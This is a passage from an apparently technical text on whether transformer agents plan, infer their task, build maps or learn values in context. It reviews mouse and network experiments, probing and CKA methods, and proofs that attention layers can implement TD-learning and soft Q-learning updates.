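One remedy is to reverse the transition probabilities from time to time, so that the action that usually led to state a now usually leads to state b. After a reward at state a, the better choice is then action A in some periods and action B in others, so no fixed response to the reward's location works in both. A planner only has to update its estimates of where the actions lead.

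Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) used this version with 17 mice over about 230,000 trials in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. The mice adapted to both kinds of change, somewhat faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards moved. Their behaviour also differed greatly between versions with fixed and changing transitions, which suggests that they used different strategies.

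The planner's signature also changes when it has to learn the transitions. The planner takes the action it expects to lead to the better state. A common transition confirms this expectation, which makes the planner more likely to repeat the action whether or not a reward follows, while a rare transition weakens the expectation. The interaction between reward and transition, which is the classic signature of planning, therefore shrinks. In the mice, the interaction for the most recent trial was indistinguishable from zero. The best-fitting model nevertheless combined planning with model-free learning, so an investigator who looked only for the classic signature would have missed the planning component.

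For a trained network, reversals make imitation harder but don't rule it out. If reversals occur during training, the network can track which state is better and which way the transitions currently run. These two unknowns have four combinations, and a network can easily store the best action for each. The test becomes stronger as the number of possible layouts grows. With 20 passages that might each be open or closed, there are more than a million layouts, far too many to store an answer for each. The network must then calculate something from the particular layout, although this could still be a set of values worked out in advance.

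Another remedy is to change the value of an outcome without changing how to reach it. In a typical outcome revaluation experiment, an animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavor. The experimenter then makes one flavor unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. Finally, the animal chooses between the levers while neither delivers food, so it cannot learn from new results. If it avoids the lever for the unattractive flavor, it must have information about which outcome each lever produces. An agent that stores only how good each lever has been would treat them alike. The second lever is a control, because a general loss of appetite would reduce presses on both.

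Revaluation therefore tests whether a choice depends on a specific predicted outcome. Passing doesn't show that the agent searched, because an agent with a successor representation also passes, as in the first chapter's example of the emptied dish. For an in-context agent, an experimenter could add one memory token that records an unrewarded visit to the old goal and another that records a reward somewhere else. A correct choice from a distant place would show that the new information had affected that decision. An incorrect choice would be harder to interpret in Fang and Rajan's agents. The reward never moved within a training maze, so an agent might fail only because it had never seen contradictory memories.

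### Shortcuts through unvisited places

An agent in a gridworld can also show what it has learned by departing from the path stored in its memory. Fang and Rajan gave their agent a record of a roundabout walk to the reward and checked whether it took a shortest route, often through places it had never visited. They used two arrangements, each with a fixed start, goal and recorded walk, and repeated both in 100 environments with new sensory codes. The agent took a shortest route in over 60% of the runs, compared with 2% for random moves.

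The result rules out more than the comparison with random moves suggests. An agent that retraced the recorded walk would reach the goal every time but never score on this test, because the walk was not a shortest route. The same is true of a tabular Q-learner or a planner limited to the recorded moves. The agent has a usable map in the sense that it can leave the walk in the right direction, which requires information about how places relate to each other that no single memory contains.

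In an open grid, an agent can take a shortcut if it knows the goal's direction, without using that map to search through the places in between. Fang and Rajan explain the shortcuts this way, and the positions they decoded from the network support their explanation (see the next chapter). A planner that knew how grids work would take the same routes, so shortcuts in a grid without walls cannot show whether an agent is planning.

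The test also does not establish how much of the map came from the recorded walk, since the weights could already contain the grid's layout. The 100 repetitions varied only the codes, so they show that the behavior does not depend on particular codes but provide little evidence about detours of other shapes.

### Recognizing the task

If the layout is already in the weights, the agent only has to match the new codes to places. This is task inference, the simpler alternative to planning described in the first chapter. The agent identifies its task and gives a learned response, as the latent-state agent does with two possible tasks.

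Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argue that recurrent meta-RL agents work in roughly this way, with the network's activity serving as a belief state, a set of probabilities for the possible situations that summarizes the evidence so far. To test this, they trained a control agent whose activity they reset after every episode, so it could not carry over anything it had learned. From the second episode on, they told it which task it was in. If the ordinary agent carries over only the identity of the task, the two should perform alike.

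The two agents behaved the same way in two small environments. In the first, one of two levers always gave a reward. Both agents chose at random on the first pull and correctly on the next nine, averaging 9.5 rewards out of 10. In the second, the goal was at one end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

These environments are too simple to settle the question. Each contained only two tasks, so an agent that knew which one it was in knew everything it needed to act well. An agent that had learned the value of each lever, or the route to the goal, would have behaved in the same way. The experiment does show that knowing the task is enough to explain this performance. Alver and Precup also point to failures that fit their account. In one, an agent that Houthooft and colleagues had trained to move a simulated ant forward could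 not move it backward. But an agent that had learned a poor general method might fail there too.

Alver and Precup use the same account to explain why Wang and colleagues' agent looked like a planner. They argue that an agent has to model the transitions and rewards of its task to keep its beliefs accurate. This holds for many tasks, but not for the one Wang and colleagues used. In that task, the agent can see which second-step state it has reached. The transition probabilities are the same whichever state is better, so they cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the agent can have exact beliefs without modelling them.

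In Fang and Rajan's mazes, the new codes prevent the agent from recalling a training task. In the tree mazes the shape is also new, because they trained the agent on trees with some branches missing and tested it on the complete tree. But the agent could infer a more abstract task and respond to it. The grid has only 25 × 24 = 600 combinations of agent and goal locations, and once the agent knows both locations, a rule about direction covers every combination. This strategy requires real inference about a new environment but no search, and it would pass every behavioral test that Fang and Rajan ran in the grid.

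If agents infer their task, it might be possible to find their beliefs about it in the network. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues looked for these beliefs in tasks simple enough to calculate the ideal beliefs exactly (*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, 2025). They trained one small network to translate the agent's internal states into ideal beliefs and another to translate ideal beliefs back into internal states. For each direction, they measured how far the translated states were from their targets and how much the agent's return changed when it acted on them. If the agent's internal states are equivalent to the ideal beliefs, both translations should work.

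In a task with two levers, an ordinary recurrent agent earned close to the ideal return. A separate network could translate the activity of the agent's recurrent layer into an ideal agent's beliefs, but translating the beliefs into the activity worked poorly, so the activity must have distinguished between histories that an ideal agent would treat as the same. Even an untrained recurrent layer allowed a good translation into beliefs, because it kept a detailed record of past events and the translating network could infer the beliefs from that record. Reading a belief from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network computed it.

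Kuo and colleagues found that agents also trained to predict their next observations and rewards came closer to the ideal beliefs, and that this sometimes affected behavior. In a version of Wang and colleagues' eleven-lever task, the ordinary agent learned to pull the informative lever first but did not consistently use the information it gained, while the agent trained on predictions did both. Wang and colleagues' agent had succeeded with a reward input specially coded to make learning easier, which Kuo and colleagues did not use. The same architecture can therefore seem to have or lack a sophisticated strategy depending on the form of its input.

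### Tests of posterior sampling

For DPTs, the theory makes a more precise prediction about how the agent should use its beliefs. A posterior sampler calculates the probability of each possible task θ from the record D and chooses actions with probabilities

π(a | D) = Σ K(a | θ) p(θ | D)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks and K(a | θ) is the probability of action a if the task is θ. Thompson sampling is the case where K always picks the best action for θ. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues derived two properties that such an agent must have and tested for both using only the network's outputs.

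The first property is sufficient-statistic invariance. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that retains everything relevant to the unknown task. For the simpler bandits in the study, it consists of the number of pulls and the total payout of each lever. Two records with the same summary must therefore lead a posterior sampler to the same action probabilities. For example, it treats a record of a lever paying 1, 0, 1, 0 the same as a record of that lever paying 0, 0, 1, 1, provided that the payout probabilities don't change over time.

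Chen and colleagues compared such pairs of records in 5,000 environments for each test. The DPT failed at every record length and in all three kinds of bandit, whether it collected the record itself or received it from another agent. As the previous chapter explained, sensitivity to order was not the main cause of these failures.

Under the martingale property, an agent's probabilities may move up or down with new evidence, but the agent cannot expect them to move in a particular direction. If it did, it should have moved them already. Suppose an agent thinks a lever is equally likely to give a reward with probability 0.9 or 0.1. It expects a reward half the time. A reward would raise its probability for the better case to 0.9, and no reward would lower it to 0.1. These two results average 0.5, the probability it started with.

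Testing this requires a network that can predict its own future actions and rewards, but an ordinary DPT predicts only actions. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in the record. They let each variant continue a record with its own predictions 5,000 times and compared its average action probabilities afterward with those at the start. DPT′ failed every test, and GDPT passed only two, both with levers that either give a reward or don't.

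The GDPT result is more informative than the DPT′ result, because DPT′ might fail this test even with perfect training. DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best lever, which is on average higher than the reward of the lever the agent would pull, so its imagined futures may be too optimistic.

These failures rule out exact posterior sampling in the networks that Chen and colleagues trained, given their assumptions about how the levers give rewards, but they do not show that the networks were far from it. With 5,000 comparisons, a test can detect a very small average difference. Many of the reported p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if the true average were zero) were below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is strong evidence that a difference exists but does not measure its size. In one kind of bandit, GDPT performed almost as well as Thompson sampling despite failing both tests.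 So a network may infer its task approximately, with some sensitivity to irrelevant details, and still act on that inference.

The results also apply only indirectly to mazes. Chen and colleagues left tasks with several states for future work. Their standard DPT also received information about each item's position in the record, which Fang and Rajan's network does not receive. More importantly, bandits have no transitions, so there is nothing to plan. Even a perfect posterior sampler would have to find the best action for the maze it sampled, which it could do by searching that maze or by looking up a stored answer.

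## Decoding a map of the environment

An agent that takes shortcuts through unvisited places must have some information about how places are arranged, but its behavior does not show how the network represents that information. A more direct approach is to record the network's activity for every place in a new maze. If the agent has built a map from its context, the activity should be more similar for nearby places than for distant ones.

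### Activity for every place

Fang and Rajan gave the network a record of exploration in a held-out maze and then queried each state in turn. They saved the query token's vector after each layer, which in the grid gives 25 vectors of 512 numbers per layer. The record stays the same across queries, so any difference between two vectors comes from the queried state and what the network retrieved about it.

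To visualize these vectors, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted each vector along the first two. When the record held a single transition, the points for the grid were in no particular order. With 250 transitions, more than any record in training, the points formed a recognizable grid with neighbors next to each other.

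The grid hardly changed when Fang and Rajan set every reward in the record to zero, although with rewards present, the goal's point was sometimes farther from the others. An agent that stored only values would have nothing to store in a maze without rewards, so the network must organize places by something other than value.

In the tree maze, the points formed a branching shape that roughly followed the maze's layout. The network seems to represent which part of the tree a place is in more clearly than the place's exact position.

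### Scoring the map

A flat picture shows only two of the 512 dimensions, so Fang and Rajan also calculated a score, centered kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two tables, each with a row and a column for every state. The first contains the true closeness of each pair of states, K(i, j) = γ^d(i, j), where d is the number of moves between them and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The second contains the similarity of their activity, L(i, j) = (xᵢ − x̄) · (xⱼ − x̄), where xᵢ is the vector for state i and x̄ is the average vector. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give the formula as

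CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)), where HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here n is the number of states, and H is the identity matrix with 1/n subtracted from every entry. Multiplying a table by H on both sides removes its row and column averages. The trace, tr, then multiplies matching entries of the two centered tables and adds the results. The score is much like a correlation and equals 1 when the centered tables are proportional.

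Take a corridor with three places, A, B and C, and let γ be 0.5. The closeness is 1 for a place and itself, 0.5 for neighbors, and 0.25 for A and C. Centering turns this into:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | −0.14 | −0.31 |
| B | −0.14 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| C | −0.31 | −0.14 | 0.44 |

Suppose the network represents A, B and C by the single numbers −1, 0 and 1. The activity table then has 1 for A with A and C with C, −1 for A with C, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the products gives 1.5. Dividing this by the size of each table (the square root of the sum of its squared entries, 0.86 for one and 2 for the other) gives a score of 0.87. If the network put C between A and B, the score would fall to 0.58.

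But suppose the network gives the three places vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. All three are equally far apart, so the activity doesn't show their order, yet the score is 0.96. Random vectors with hundreds of numbers are nearly at right angles, so a network without any map can score well. With the values of γ that Fang and Rajan used, random vectors of 512 numbers would score about 0.5 on average in the grid and about 0.6 in the full tree.

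Murphy and colleagues demonstrated this problem with random matrices and brain recordings. As they added columns to a random matrix, its CKA score against another random matrix approached the maximum. Shuffling the brain recordings, so that they no longer matched the images people had seen, barely lowered the score. A corrected version of CKA gave about zero in both cases. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a language model's representations also raised the uncorrected score.

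Fang and Rajan do not mention using the correction, so the trends in their scores are more informative than the levels. Across 100 held-out grids, alignment rose as the record grew, and layer 2 consistently scored highest. Each vector has 512 numbers at every record length, so vector size alone cannot explain the rise. But the score could also rise if the vectors spread out in more directions without forming a map. Recomputing the score after shuffling which vector belongs to which state would distinguish between these explanations. For the grid, the PCA plots already suggest a real map.

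The alignment score is harder to interpret in the tree. It rose with context, as it did in the grid, but stayed lower. Fang and Rajan chose the γ that maximized alignment, which was 0.8 for the grid and 0.6 for the tree. With γ at 0.6, two places 6 moves apart have a closeness of 0.05, and two places 12 moves apart have a closeness of 0.002. The score therefore depends mostly on close neighbors and is barely affected by whether the network separates the two halves of the maze, as the pictures show it does. Removing the rewards changed the tree's alignment considerably but left the branching shape intact. Fang and Rajan acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and suggest that other metrics may suit trees better.

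### The same place in different mazes

CKA compares locations only within one grid, so its score would not change if the network rotated its representation of each new grid by a different angle. Fang and Rajan therefore also compared activity across 100 test grids with different codes. For each pair of grids, they correlated the activity vectors for the same location and the vectors for different locations.

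With little context, the vectors were highly correlated whether or not their locations matched. As the context grew, the correlation became higher for matching locations than for different ones. When Fang and Rajan plotted 50 grids together, the vectors for matching locations clustered in layers 2 and 3. The vectors for goals also clustered, which they consider notable because the goal's location varies. But the test set has only two goal locations, so shared location could explain part of that clustering.

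The recorded actions probably make this alignment possible. "Up" means the same thing in every grid, and an agent that moves into the boundary stays in place, which reveals an edge. In the tree, moving to the parent fails at the root, and moving to a child fails at the bottom. This may be why alignment between trees was strongest near the root and the bottom and weakest in between.

Fang and Rajan compare these results to a theory in neuroscience in which the entorhinal cortex stores the structure that environments share and the hippocampus stores the details of each one. The results also fit the possibility, raised in earlier chapters, that the network stores the grid's layout in its weights and uses the record only to match new codes to places.

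### Reading a variable with a linear probe

A linear probe tests for a specific variable instead of overall similarity. It predicts a variable v, such as the queried state's column in the grid, from a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the network's activity r. Fang and Rajan fitted their probes by ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and a constant b to minimize

Σᵢ (vᵢ − w · rᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

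The first term is the squared prediction error over all examples. The second penalizes large weights, which keeps the probe from relying on accidental patterns. The procedure has four steps:

1. Select 600 tasks at random, leaving out any whose record contains no reward. Use 90% of them to fit the probe and 10% to test it.
2. In each task, query every state that appears in the record and save the network's activity at one layer.
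3. Rescale each of the 512 numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1. Choose α from ten values between 1 and 10,000 by repeatedly fitting the probe to four fifths of the fitting data and checking it on the remaining fifth.
4. Refit the probe to all the fitting data with the best α, and measure its accuracy on the test tasks.

Fang and Rajan predicted the sine and cosine of each angle separately and converted them back, because 359° and 1° are close together as angles but numerically far apart. They used logistic regression for yes-or-no variables. They also probed the memory tokens, using the latest appearance of each transition in the record because later tokens can draw on more experience. Later chapters report the results for values, positions, headings and the path to the reward.

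Success is more informative when the probe is tested on whole tasks held out from its training. The probe cannot succeed by memorizing codes, because the test tasks have different ones. It also uses the same weights for all mazes, so it works only if the network represents the variable in the same way in each. It would fail if the network's map of each maze were accurate but rotated differently from one maze to the next.

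The tree probes used the transformer's test set, but the 600 grid tasks came from its training set. Fang and Rajan chose these tasks because they cover many more goal locations than the test set. Success on these tasks shows that the probe generalizes across tasks, but not that the transformer represents the variable equally well in mazes it never trained on.

Low probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, makes this point.

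A more basic difficulty is that the network's input determines all of its activity, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could reconstruct the maze from the raw record without the network. *Before the Choice* (2026) therefore includes comparison with such reconstructions in what it means to find a representation. Fang and Rajan include such a baseline for kernel alignment by scoring the raw codes. For the probes, an untrained network of the same design would be a useful comparison, since Kuo and colleagues found that even an untrained recurrent layer can support good decoding.

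### Similar codes and deeper networks

The agent's input already contains part of a map, because nearby places have similar codes. This similarity cannot explain why the map improves with more context, since the codes stay the same as the context grows, but it could make the map easier to build.

To find out, Fang and Rajan trained networks on tree mazes with uncorrelated codes. The first layer still roughly separated the two main branches, but the branching shape was less clear than before. Alignment between mazes looked similar to the original result. The network can therefore recover the coarse structure from transitions alone, and similar codes seem to add some of the detail. Their published checks of the map mostly cover the tree, so it is less certain how much similar codes contribute to the grid map, which is much clearer.

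They also tried a network with six layers. The branching shape appeared again, this time in the middle layers, but the first layer was disorganized and the last was hard to interpret. Someone who examined only one layer could therefore miss the map. In both variants, alignment between mazes followed much the same pattern as in the original network.

### Whether the network uses its map

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example of a variable that is readable but unused, in image-processing transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activity with activity from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there.

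Researchers have debated this issue for a task very similar to Fang and Rajan's. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) gave language models random walks on a grid where each place was named with an arbitrary word. As the walk grew longer, the models' activity came to mirror the grid, and the models began to predict valid next words. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganized activity made the predictions possible.

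*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes that the grid is a by-product of how the model predicts the next word. The model can find a valid next word by recalling which word followed the current one earlier. To do this, some attention heads copy information from each word to the next, and on a random walk those two words are always neighbors. Arditi gave 16 places random vectors and added to each one the average of its neighbors' vectors. One round of this mixing produced a clear grid in PCA.

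Arditi then switched off groups of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Removing the 32 heads that best performed the recall step cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid intact, so an intact grid was not enough for accurate predictions. Removing the 32 main copying heads cut accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid.

Mixing could easily occur in Fang and Rajan's agent, because each memory token already contains a state and its neighbor. A query token that averages the memories of its own state also takes in the neighbors' codes. This might explain the grid shape within one maze, but not the alignment between mazes. Mixing random codes gives vectors that point in unrelated directions in two mazes, whereas the network gives matching locations similar vectors. Alignment is therefore the stronger evidence that the network computes where places are.

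In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that language models both recall individual transitions and represent the overall structure of an environment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on either a grid or a ring, then replaced its late-layer activity at the end of a ring walk with activity from a grid walk. This almost fully transferred the preference for grid neighbors, including neighbors that were never adjacent in the ring walk. However, the grid walk that supplied the activity could have contained those transitions, so the model may still have been recalling them. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that late-layer activity controls the prediction than it is of what that activity contains.

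A map can also be useful for one task but unavailable for another. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) measured maps by correlating distances between activity vectors with distances between places, which avoids having to choose γ. Four open models reliably predicted valid next words when they continued a walk directly, but struggled when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from their answer, even though their maps were at least as good. When the models also had to learn rules such as "move two places down" from examples, they reached only about 40% accuracy on a 4-by-4 grid, while some exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates.

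Fang and Rajan trained their network only to choose good actions, so it is more likely than a general language model to use its map for navigation. But a network can use an accurate map without planning a route. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) studied a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues (2024) had reconstructed a map from this network's moves and found it very far from the true one, but Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside the network. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and for 89% of the legal moves they tested, they could read which intersection came next. When they edited the network's activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the network usually chose the move that led to the goal from there.

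Beckmann and colleagues separated two mechanisms behind the network's choice of moves. Its representation of the current intersection favored legal moves, and an internal compass favored moves toward the destination. Without the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Neither mechanism requires the network to work out a route. Training on shortest paths can produce a compass without a good map. A similar network trained this way had a compass, but only 13% of intersections were decodable to the same standard.

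Decoding an agent's position is also easier than showing that it can predict where its actions lead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a planner that balances a pole on a cart. They gave it the exact current state but added errors to its predictions of the next state. A probe could still read the state perfectly, but the planner performed worse. Fang and Rajan's alignment scores and position probes measure how the network's representations of places are arranged, without testing whether it can predict the result of a move. A successor representation for random exploration would also represent nearby places similarly.

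To plan a route, an agent needs information about transitions, but that information doesn't have to form a visible map. A search could use the transitions in the memory tokens directly, so PCA plots without a grid would not have ruled out planning.

The map and the search can even be in separate programs. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on random walks through rooms where many places looked identical. Their ordinary transformer predicted the next observation with 99% accuracy but performed badly at finding shortest paths. They made another version compress its activity into a limited set of codes, built a map from those codes, and gave the map to a separate path-finding program, which consistently found shortest paths. The network that produced the map did not do the planning,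 so finding a map inside Fang and Rajan's agent is not evidence that the agent searches it.

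## Testing for stored values

An agent with an accurate map still needs a way to choose its moves. One simple way is to store a value for every place and move wherever the value is higher. This requires no search and no sense of direction. If Fang and Rajan's agent works like this, a probe should be able to read the value of the agent's current place from the query token.

### Steps and straight lines

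With a single reward in the maze, the optimal value of a state s is

V*(s) = γ^d(s, g)

where d(s, g) is the smallest number of moves from s to the goal g. (The first chapter's convention has one discount fewer, which rescales all these values equally.)

Fang and Rajan trained linear probes to predict V* from the query token and tested them on held-out tasks. In the grid, with γ at 0.8, the average error in the last layer was as low as 0.04. The network could be storing values, but V* might also be predictable from a representation of where places are. They therefore tested a rival variable, V_e, which replaces the number of moves with the straight-line distance to the goal. The agent cannot move diagonally, so V_e does not reflect how long it needs to reach the reward.

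Two places that are both 6 moves from the goal show the difference:

| Columns and rows to the goal | Moves | V* | Straight-line distance | V_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 0.26 | 4.24 | 0.39 |
| 4 and 2 | 6 | 0.26 | 4.47 | 0.37 |

The probes predicted V_e with lower error than they predicted V*. Fang and Rajan concluded that the network represents the geometry of the grid and that V* is readable only as a side effect.

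The two variables are hard to tell apart in such a small grid. If every combination of place and goal is equally common, their correlation is 0.98. A probe that read V_e perfectly and nothing else would predict V* with an average error of about 0.036. A probe could therefore reach an error of 0.04 even if the network held no information about the number of moves.

The lower error for V_e is also weaker evidence than it seems, because V_e varies less across the grid. A probe that always guessed the same number would have an average error of about 0.13 for V_e and 0.15 for V*. Comparing the share of variance each probe explains would correct for this difference.

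The agent's input also favors V_e. Fang and Rajan generated the grid's codes from a table whose entries are σ raised to the straight-line distance between two places, where σ controls how similar nearby codes are. V_e has the same form, so the network could approximate it from the similarity of codes alone. Repeating the probe with uncorrelated codes would show how much this matters. A grid with walls would be a better test of values, because places on opposite sides of a wall can be close in a straight line but many moves apart.

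### Values in the tree

In the tree, the similarity of two places' codes depends on the number of moves between them, so the input itself helps the probe predict V*. The probe still did much worse there. With γ at 0.4 it predicted V* well, but these values are almost flat beyond two steps from the reward (0.4³ is only 0.064). With γ at 0.8, where values would be useful over longer distances, the probe explained at most 53% of the variance (r² ≤ 0.53).

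Even an r² of 0.53 requires little information about distant places. Suppose a probe gave the exact values of the four places within two steps of the reward, including the reward itself, and the same number everywhere else. Its r² in the full tree would be 0.59 if all places were equally common. This fits Fang and Rajan's description of the decoded values as reliable only within two or three steps of the reward.

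The error also increased with γ, but this is weak evidence. Guessing a constant would give an average error of about 0.02 at γ = 0.4 and 0.08 at γ = 0.8, because the values vary more when γ is higher.

The best evidence against stored values is that the agent reaches rewards from much farther than three steps away, because a value signal that fades within three steps cannot guide most of its moves.

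### What the probe could miss

The value of the current place does not determine which way to go. Places three columns to the left and right of the goal have the same V*, but their best moves are opposite. So an agent that uses values must compare the values of its actions, or of the places they lead to. For example, at 6 moves from the goal with γ at 0.8, a move toward the goal is worth 0.26, staying 0.21, and a move away 0.17.

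The agent needs only the differences between the actions' values. Its training rewards the correct action, so the network could discard the overall level of those values, which is what V* measures. A more direct test would probe for each action's value and for the differences between those values.

This gap in the test is smaller in the tree, because going to the parent is the best action at 120 of the 127 places, and that action's value equals V* there. If the network stored complete action values in a linearly readable form, the probe for V* should have detected them at most places. It could still have missed differences between actions, or values stored in a more complicated form.

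The probe also assumes that a value learner would learn the optimal values. The record comes from exploration, and the simplest value-learning methods estimate how much reward the explorer can expect if it continues exploring. In the tree, following these estimates would still lead to the reward. A walk from a distant place has to pass through the next place on the route before it reaches the reward, so the next place always has the higher value.

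These values fall much faster than V*. If γ is 0.8 and the explorer chooses each exit with equal probability, each step away from the reward leaves 32% to 47% of the previous value, or 80% if the step is into a dead end. This resembles V* with γ at about 0.4, where the probe worked well, so the probe may have picked up the value of exploration. However, the root's value would be only 0.2% of the value at a reward six steps away, and a network would need great precision to use such small numbers. Fang and Rajan's explorers were less likely to turn back than this one, so their values would fall less steeply.

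Finally, the published value results cover only the query token. Fang and Rajan also probed the memory tokens and mention the value function as an example of a variable to predict, but they report no result for it. They say they discuss only the variables they could decode accurately, which suggests that this probe did poorly. But an agent can learn values without storing them in its memory tokens in a form that this probe could decode.

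### How attention can update values

Q-learning belongs to a family of methods called temporal-difference (TD) learning. The simplest TD method estimates the value V(s) of each state s under a fixed policy, a task called policy evaluation. It updates V(s) by adding a learning rate α times the TD error, R + γV(s′) − V(s). This update has the same form as in Q-learning, with V(s′) in place of the highest action value.

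Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a stack of attention layers can carry out these updates. They used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so attention weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. The value of a state is v(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the state's code and w is a list of weights that all start at zero.

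Each memory token holds φ(s), γφ(s′) and a number y, which starts as the reward. The query token holds the code of the queried state, φ(q), and its y starts at zero. Every layer updates y in three steps:

1. Each token calculates its match with every memory j. For memory i, the match is φ(sⱼ) · (γφ(s′ᵢ) − φ(sᵢ)). For the query, it is −φ(sⱼ) · φ(q).
2. The token multiplies each match by yⱼ and adds up the results.
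3. It multiplies the total by α/n, where n is the number of memories, and adds the result to its own y.

To see why this works, suppose each yⱼ is the current TD error of memory j. A round of TD learning over the whole record updates w by α/n times the sum of yⱼφ(sⱼ). The TD error of memory i then changes by the dot product of this update with γφ(s′ᵢ) − φ(sᵢ). The layer adds that amount to yᵢ without w appearing in the network. At the query, the layer subtracts the change in the queried state's value, so the network outputs −y.

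The maze from the first chapter serves as a small example. The record contains a step from A to B with no reward and a step from B to D with a reward of 10. The query is A, γ is 0.9, α/n is 0.5, and the codes of different places do not overlap.

| | y for A to B | y for B to D | Estimated value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
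| After layer 3 | 3.38 | 1.25 | 4.5 |

The estimates for A match those the Q-learner reached after its first, second and third walks. The agent needs only one walk because each layer processes the record again.

The memory tokens in this network hold TD errors. In a maze without randomness, these errors shrink toward zero as the value estimates improve. A probe that looked for values in these tokens could therefore fail even though the network was learning values.

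The number of layers also limits how far values spread. When codes do not overlap, each layer carries information about the reward one step further back, so three layers give nonzero values only within three steps of it. Fang and Rajan's tree network has three layers, and its decoded values were reliable over about that distance. We would expect a short-range value signal from a shallow value learner, so the short range is not evidence against value learning. It also does not show that the network performs TD updates, because the network could instead detect a nearby reward by comparing codes.

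The agent's causal mask would interfere with this construction, because on a single walk the memory of the step from A to B cannot attend to the later memory of the step from B to D. The agent could avoid this problem by walking the route again, because the new memories could attend to the old ones.

In *Beyond Linear Attention*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) constructed a version with softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use. Each memory token has separate entries for the estimated value of its starting state and the discounted value of the next state. In every layer, a token averages the TD errors of the memories, giving more weight to those with similar starting states, and adds the average to its value estimate. A value probe on the memory tokens should succeed, although this network performs much the same kind of learning as the linear one.

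Xie and colleagues also proved that the error of the estimates shrinks by a constant factor with each layer, down to a limit set by the length of the record. The proof requires more than (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention, or 90% when γ is 0.8, to go to memories that start in that state. This condition is harder to meet when neighboring places have similar codes, because attention spreads to the neighbors.

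### From evaluation to better choices

Liang and Lai constructed a single layer of linear attention that carries out an update of SARSA, a method that estimates action values and uses them to improve a policy, not just evaluate a fixed one. SARSA's TD error uses the value of the action the agent actually took next, so it evaluates the agent's current behavior. The agent then favors the actions with the highest estimated values, which changes its behavior, and repeats the process. Liang and Lai gave a similar construction for actor-critic learning, which keeps separate weights for the policy and the values and uses the TD error to update both.

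Q-learning is harder to build from attention because it uses the highest value among the next actions, including actions the agent did not take. Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, solved this with two layers. In the first, each memory uses softmax attention to read tokens for the available next actions, with each action weighted in proportion to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a temperature. The second layer uses linear attention to make the update.

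The result is soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a weighted average. If the two exits from B are worth 10 and 0, the average is 8.8 at τ = 5 and 9.93 at τ = 2. Mo and colleagues proved that the update approaches ordinary Q-learning as τ approaches zero.

### Whether training produces these algorithms

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. The proofs about training are much more limited.

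For a one-layer network, Wang, Blaser and colleagues found a set of weights that training never leaves once it has entered, if each training step follows the average update. Some of these weights carry out a TD update. The researchers did not prove that training reaches the set. The one-layer network also never uses one value estimate to correct another, which is the most distinctive part of TD learning, because all estimates start at zero and the first update depends only on immediate rewards.

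In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) proved that weights capable of in-context TD learning are among the global minimizers of a training loss for policy evaluation. Xie and colleagues proved a similar result for softmax attention, within a restricted family of weights and in the limit of very long records and very deep networks. These results explain why training might settle on TD learning, but the same loss could have other minimizers that work differently.

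Liang and Lai's convergence proof covers both SARSA and actor-critic, but it requires training to start near a solution. Mo and colleagues proved a similar result for soft Q-learning. In the random tasks they analyzed, the worst-case number of training steps grows in proportion to 1/τ⁵ at low temperatures τ. Halving the temperature can therefore require 32 times as many steps, so the update becomes harder to learn as it gets closer to ordinary Q-learning.

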